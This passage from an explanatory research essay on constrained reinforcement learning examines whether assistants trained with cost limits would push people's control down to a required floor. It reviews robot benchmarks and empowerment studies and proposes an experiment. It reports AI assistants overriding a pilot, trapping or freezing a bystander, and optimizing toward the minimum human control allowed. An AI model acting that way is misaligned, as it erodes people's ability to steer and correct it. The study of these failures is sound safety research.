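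On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, the proportional term damped the oscillations at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200 while reward stayed high. A larger K also reduced the oscillations, but when K was very large, the weight jumped between extremes and the robot received less reward.

These methods take longer to correct a violation when rewards are larger. If every reward is ten times as large, the right value of λ is too, and λ takes longer to reach it. Stooke and colleagues found that multiplying rewards by ten had the same effect on training as dividing all the settings that control λ by ten. Rescaling the reward and cost gradients to equal size removed the effect. Without such a correction, an assistant whose task became more valuable would take longer to restore a person's control after breaking the floor.

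Damping does not ensure that the final cost is close to the limit. *Safety-Gymnasium* reports that CPPO-PID, which uses damping, was far over the limit less often during training than PPO-Lag. But CPPO-PID finished within 10 percent of the limit on only 3 of the 26 tasks.

### Settling near the limit

If λ is above zero, it stops changing only when the cost equals the limit. When the limit binds, a primal-dual method that converges will therefore end with the cost at the limit and λ equal to the multiplier.

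At each update, constrained policy optimization (CPO) uses a linear approximation to predict how small changes in the policy would affect reward and cost. It then chooses the change predicted to raise reward most without pushing the cost over its limit. If the predictions are accurate, the policy improves until its cost reaches the limit, and later updates keep it there. Errors in the approximation can push the cost over the limit.

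*Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (Ma, Ji and Gao, 2024) compares CPO with the paper's own method, ACPO, and three others on four navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. The table shows the average final cost.

| Method | CarGoal1 | CarCircle1 | PointGoal1 | PointCircle1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACPO | 26.9 | 24.3 | 26.7 | 1.1 |
| IPO | 27.5 | 26.8 | 27.9 | 6.2 |
| CPO | 27.7 | 35.1 | 26.4 | 12.9 |
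| CRPO | 30.4 | 33.2 | 29.9 | 109.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 21.0 | 151.6 | 33.5 | 92.0 |

On the first three tasks, seven of the nine results for ACPO, IPO and CPO are between 26 and 28, slightly over the limit. Ma and colleagues rate a cost as better the closer it is to the limit, whether above or below it, so on CarGoal1 they rank 26.9 ahead of 21.0. A floor on human control would need a different standard, as it would with the boundary-seeking method.

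ACPO changes its budget during training. It alternates between maximizing reward within the current budget and minimizing cost without losing reward. If the policy settles at a cost other than 25, ACPO sets the next budget part of the way from that cost to 25, so it corrects for unused budget as well as for excess cost. With a fraction of one half, a policy that settled at 35 would get a budget of 30, and a policy that settled at 5 would get a budget of 15.

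*Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts with a loose budget and tightens it. In a task where a drone flies in a circle, reward and cost were at first close to those of a system with no cost limit, and the cost then gradually fell to the limit.

On another task, they set the limit close to the cost that an unrestricted system incurred anyway. Their method almost matched the unrestricted reward, while some other methods got much less. So a limit can make learning harder even when it hardly affects the best plan.

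### Stopping well inside the limit

On PointCircle1, ACPO finished at a cost of 1.1 and earned 27.1 points, while CPO finished at 12.9 and earned 32.7. Ma and colleagues think the task was too simple for a changing budget to help much. In general, they warn that methods with a fixed budget can get stuck at overcautious policies that small changes don't improve.

Some methods are designed to keep the agent short of the limit. Interior-point policy optimization (IPO) adds log(cost limit − cost)/t to the reward, a term that falls without bound as the cost approaches the limit. If each extra unit of cost earns p points of reward, the best policy stops 1/(pt) units short of the limit and gives up 1/t points. In the earlier example, where extra cost earned 0.2 points per unit, the gap would be 5 units with t = 1 and half a unit with t = 10.

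The gap also shrinks as p grows, so a person's protection under such a rule would weaken as the task became more valuable. The rule may also fail if training starts over the limit or the cost estimates are noisy. This may be why IPO finished slightly over the limit on three of the four tasks.

A robot can also stay inside the limit because it has learned so little that it hardly gets anywhere and meets few hazards. On a task in which a four-legged robot must reach a series of goals, PPO-Lag finished with a cost of zero but only 5 percent of PPO's reward.

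*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) describes COX-Q, a method that gathers data with one policy while training another for use. Where the estimated cost is below the limit, the data-gathering policy tries actions that might bring more reward, but only as far as the remaining budget permits. If 2 units of budget are left and each unit of change in its actions adds half a unit of cost, they can change by at most 4 units. Where the estimated cost is over the limit, the policy looks for changes that neither raise cost nor lower reward.

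On velocity tasks with a cost limit of 5, the data-gathering policy's cost levelled off near the limit, but the trained policy's cost in tests quickly fell almost to zero. The data-gathering policy has a rule for using up the allowed cost, while the trained policy learns from cost estimates that leave out the lowest predictions, which makes it cautious.

They also tested COX-Q in simulated traffic with a penalty limit of 0.01, where each collision or other serious error added a penalty of 10. At an intersection, it made 14 such errors in 2,000 test runs, the fewest of five methods. The penalty averaged 0.07 per run before discounting, well above the limit.

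Excessive caution did not prevent collisions either. In an overtaking task, a rival method ran out of time in 887 of 2,000 runs and still had 97 collisions. COX-Q never ran out of time and had 99 collisions. The researchers trained each method only once on these tasks, so small differences mean little.

*SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the cost limit to zero for all its baselines. Since cost cannot be negative, the weight in a primal-dual method can then never fall. For the assistant, the equivalent is a floor at the person's starting level of 5 bits.

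### How human control differs from cost

A robot simulator measures the constrained quantity at every step, but an assistant has to estimate how much control people have, and training brings only that estimate to the required minimum. If the estimate is wrong, better training makes the assistant reach the wrong level of control more precisely.

Safety Gym runs also end after 1,000 steps, and each new run has a new layout, so a mistake in one run does not restrict what the robot can do in the next. In contrast, people who lose options because of an AI's actions may not get them back.

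Suppose a primal-dual assistant must leave a person at least 3 bits of control, and the amount it leaves would swing half a bit above and below that floor. Suppose also that the assistant cannot restore an option once it has removed it. Its first downward swing leaves the person with 2.5 bits. The penalty weight on lost control then rises, but the assistant cannot bring the options back, so the person stays below the floor.

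Methods that begin with a loose budget would be worse still, because they permit large violations early in training. Designers could avoid this by training the assistant entirely in simulation, but the simulator would have to predict how people behave.

People also respond to what an AI does. Most of the robot tasks include nothing that reacts to the agent in this way, although other vehicles do in the traffic simulations. All the methods performed relatively poorly at overtaking, where surrounding cars changed lanes instantly and without signalling.

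People's reactions could increase or reduce the control they keep. Someone who notices options disappearing may withdraw the assistant's access to their accounts. If the assistant expects this, keeping more options open may serve its task, and it may leave people more control than the minimum requires. Someone else may get used to having fewer options and stop checking whether the others still exist.

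A more capable optimizer should finish closer to a binding limit, since it would leave less of the budget unused and correct violations more accurately.

The robot evidence for this is indirect. On a velocity task with a humanoid robot, none of the methods that Li and colleagues compared with COX-Q could make the robot walk fast enough to exceed the speed limit, so their measured violations stayed near zero. A method that made the robot walk better could have earned more reward by approaching the limit. None of these comparisons varies only the optimizer's ability, so the prediction rests mainly on theory.

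None of these results come from language models either. A developer could test the prediction on one by training it to be helpful while capping the average harm score of its answers. If the cap restricted the most helpful behaviour, the average score should, according to the theory, rise to the cap and stay there.

### Assistants trained to increase human control

Most experiments on AI and human control have made control part of the objective. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) added a weighted measure of human control to an assistant's ordinary reward, which rewarded the assistant for leaving people more control but did not require it to leave them a minimum.

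In one simulation, a person in the middle of a grid was surrounded by blocks that an assistant could move. When any square could be the goal, an assistant that tried to work out the person's goal succeeded in half of 100 trials, and sometimes failed because it put a block on the goal. An assistant that increased the person's control succeeded every time, but the person needed 4.8 steps on average. When there were only two candidate goals, one of them correct, the first assistant also succeeded every time, and the person needed only 2.6 steps on average.

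They then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of an AI copilot. To save time, the copilot estimated control from how much the craft's final position varied over ten random continuations. People landed successfully 33 percent of the time with this copilot and 17 percent of the time with one that had no reward for control.

The weight on control had to be small. When it was too large, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, because a stable craft scored well on the measure. Even with a suitable weight, some participants said they gained stability but had less command of the sideways thrusters. Participants rated their control at 4.7 out of 7 with this copilot and 3.6 with the other, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. The copilot clearly improved performance, but the evidence that people felt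 more in control is weaker.

Such assistants can also take control from a bystander, as the grid-world results at the start showed. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) describes a layout where the user and the bystander each had to reach a goal. The assistant freed the user by pushing a box into a corridor, which trapped the bystander. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside and leaving the box alone.

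The bystander lost control in 106 of 110 versions of this layout. In the other four, the goal was in the corridor, and the assistant could not block it with the box. In Yang and colleagues' tests, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them back helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much. Another assistant, which could freeze the bystander for four steps, did so more often as training went on.

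Adding the bystander's control to the objective largely solved the problem, but the user then earned less reward. The bystander gained control in 52 percent of the 106 layouts and saw no significant change in the rest.

These results support the claim that optimization can reduce control when the objective does not include it, sometimes for no benefit. But they come from hand-designed layouts with a narrow passage, and disempowerment does not occur in every layout.

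*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* reports a study of 18 programmers, who 78 percent of the time preferred the coding assistant trained to increase their control. Its suggestions had a 31 percent higher acceptance rate than those of a strong alternative. This suggests that people value such help, but the assistant had no separate task that would reward it for taking control away.

### An experiment that would test a floor

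None of these experiments trains an AI to maximize a task reward while leaving people a required minimum of control. The grid worlds would be a good place to try this first, because they are small enough for researchers to calculate people's control accurately.

The assistant could earn reward for delivering boxes to a depot, in layouts where the fastest way to work blocks a corridor that people use. Each person would have a separate floor on their control. Before training, researchers would calculate the best permitted plan for each layout to see whether the floor binds. They would also include layouts where it does not, to distinguish an assistant that stops at the floor from one that reduces control for other reasons.

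They would then train assistants with a primal-dual method, its damped version, CPO and IPO. For each one, they would record people's final control, the lowest level it reached during training, and which options survived. Four variations would test the differences between cost and control:

- The assistant receives either the exact level of control or an estimate of it.
- It can pull boxes back, or it can only push them.
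- The simulated people follow fixed rules, or they learn from what the assistant does.
- Training is short with a small network, or long with a large one.

If the theory carries over, longer training should bring people's control closer to the floor wherever the floor binds, and leave it higher where the task benefits from people's freedom of movement. Assistants that rely on estimates should leave people below the floor more often, and those that can only push boxes should cause more permanent losses. If well-trained assistants kept people far above a binding floor, they would be giving up reward, and researchers would need to find out why.

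A later version could replace the simulated people with real ones. In the spacecraft game, for example, the copilot could earn reward for saving fuel while leaving the pilot a minimum level of control. Researchers could then compare the measured level of control with pilots' actual ability to change course when they want to.
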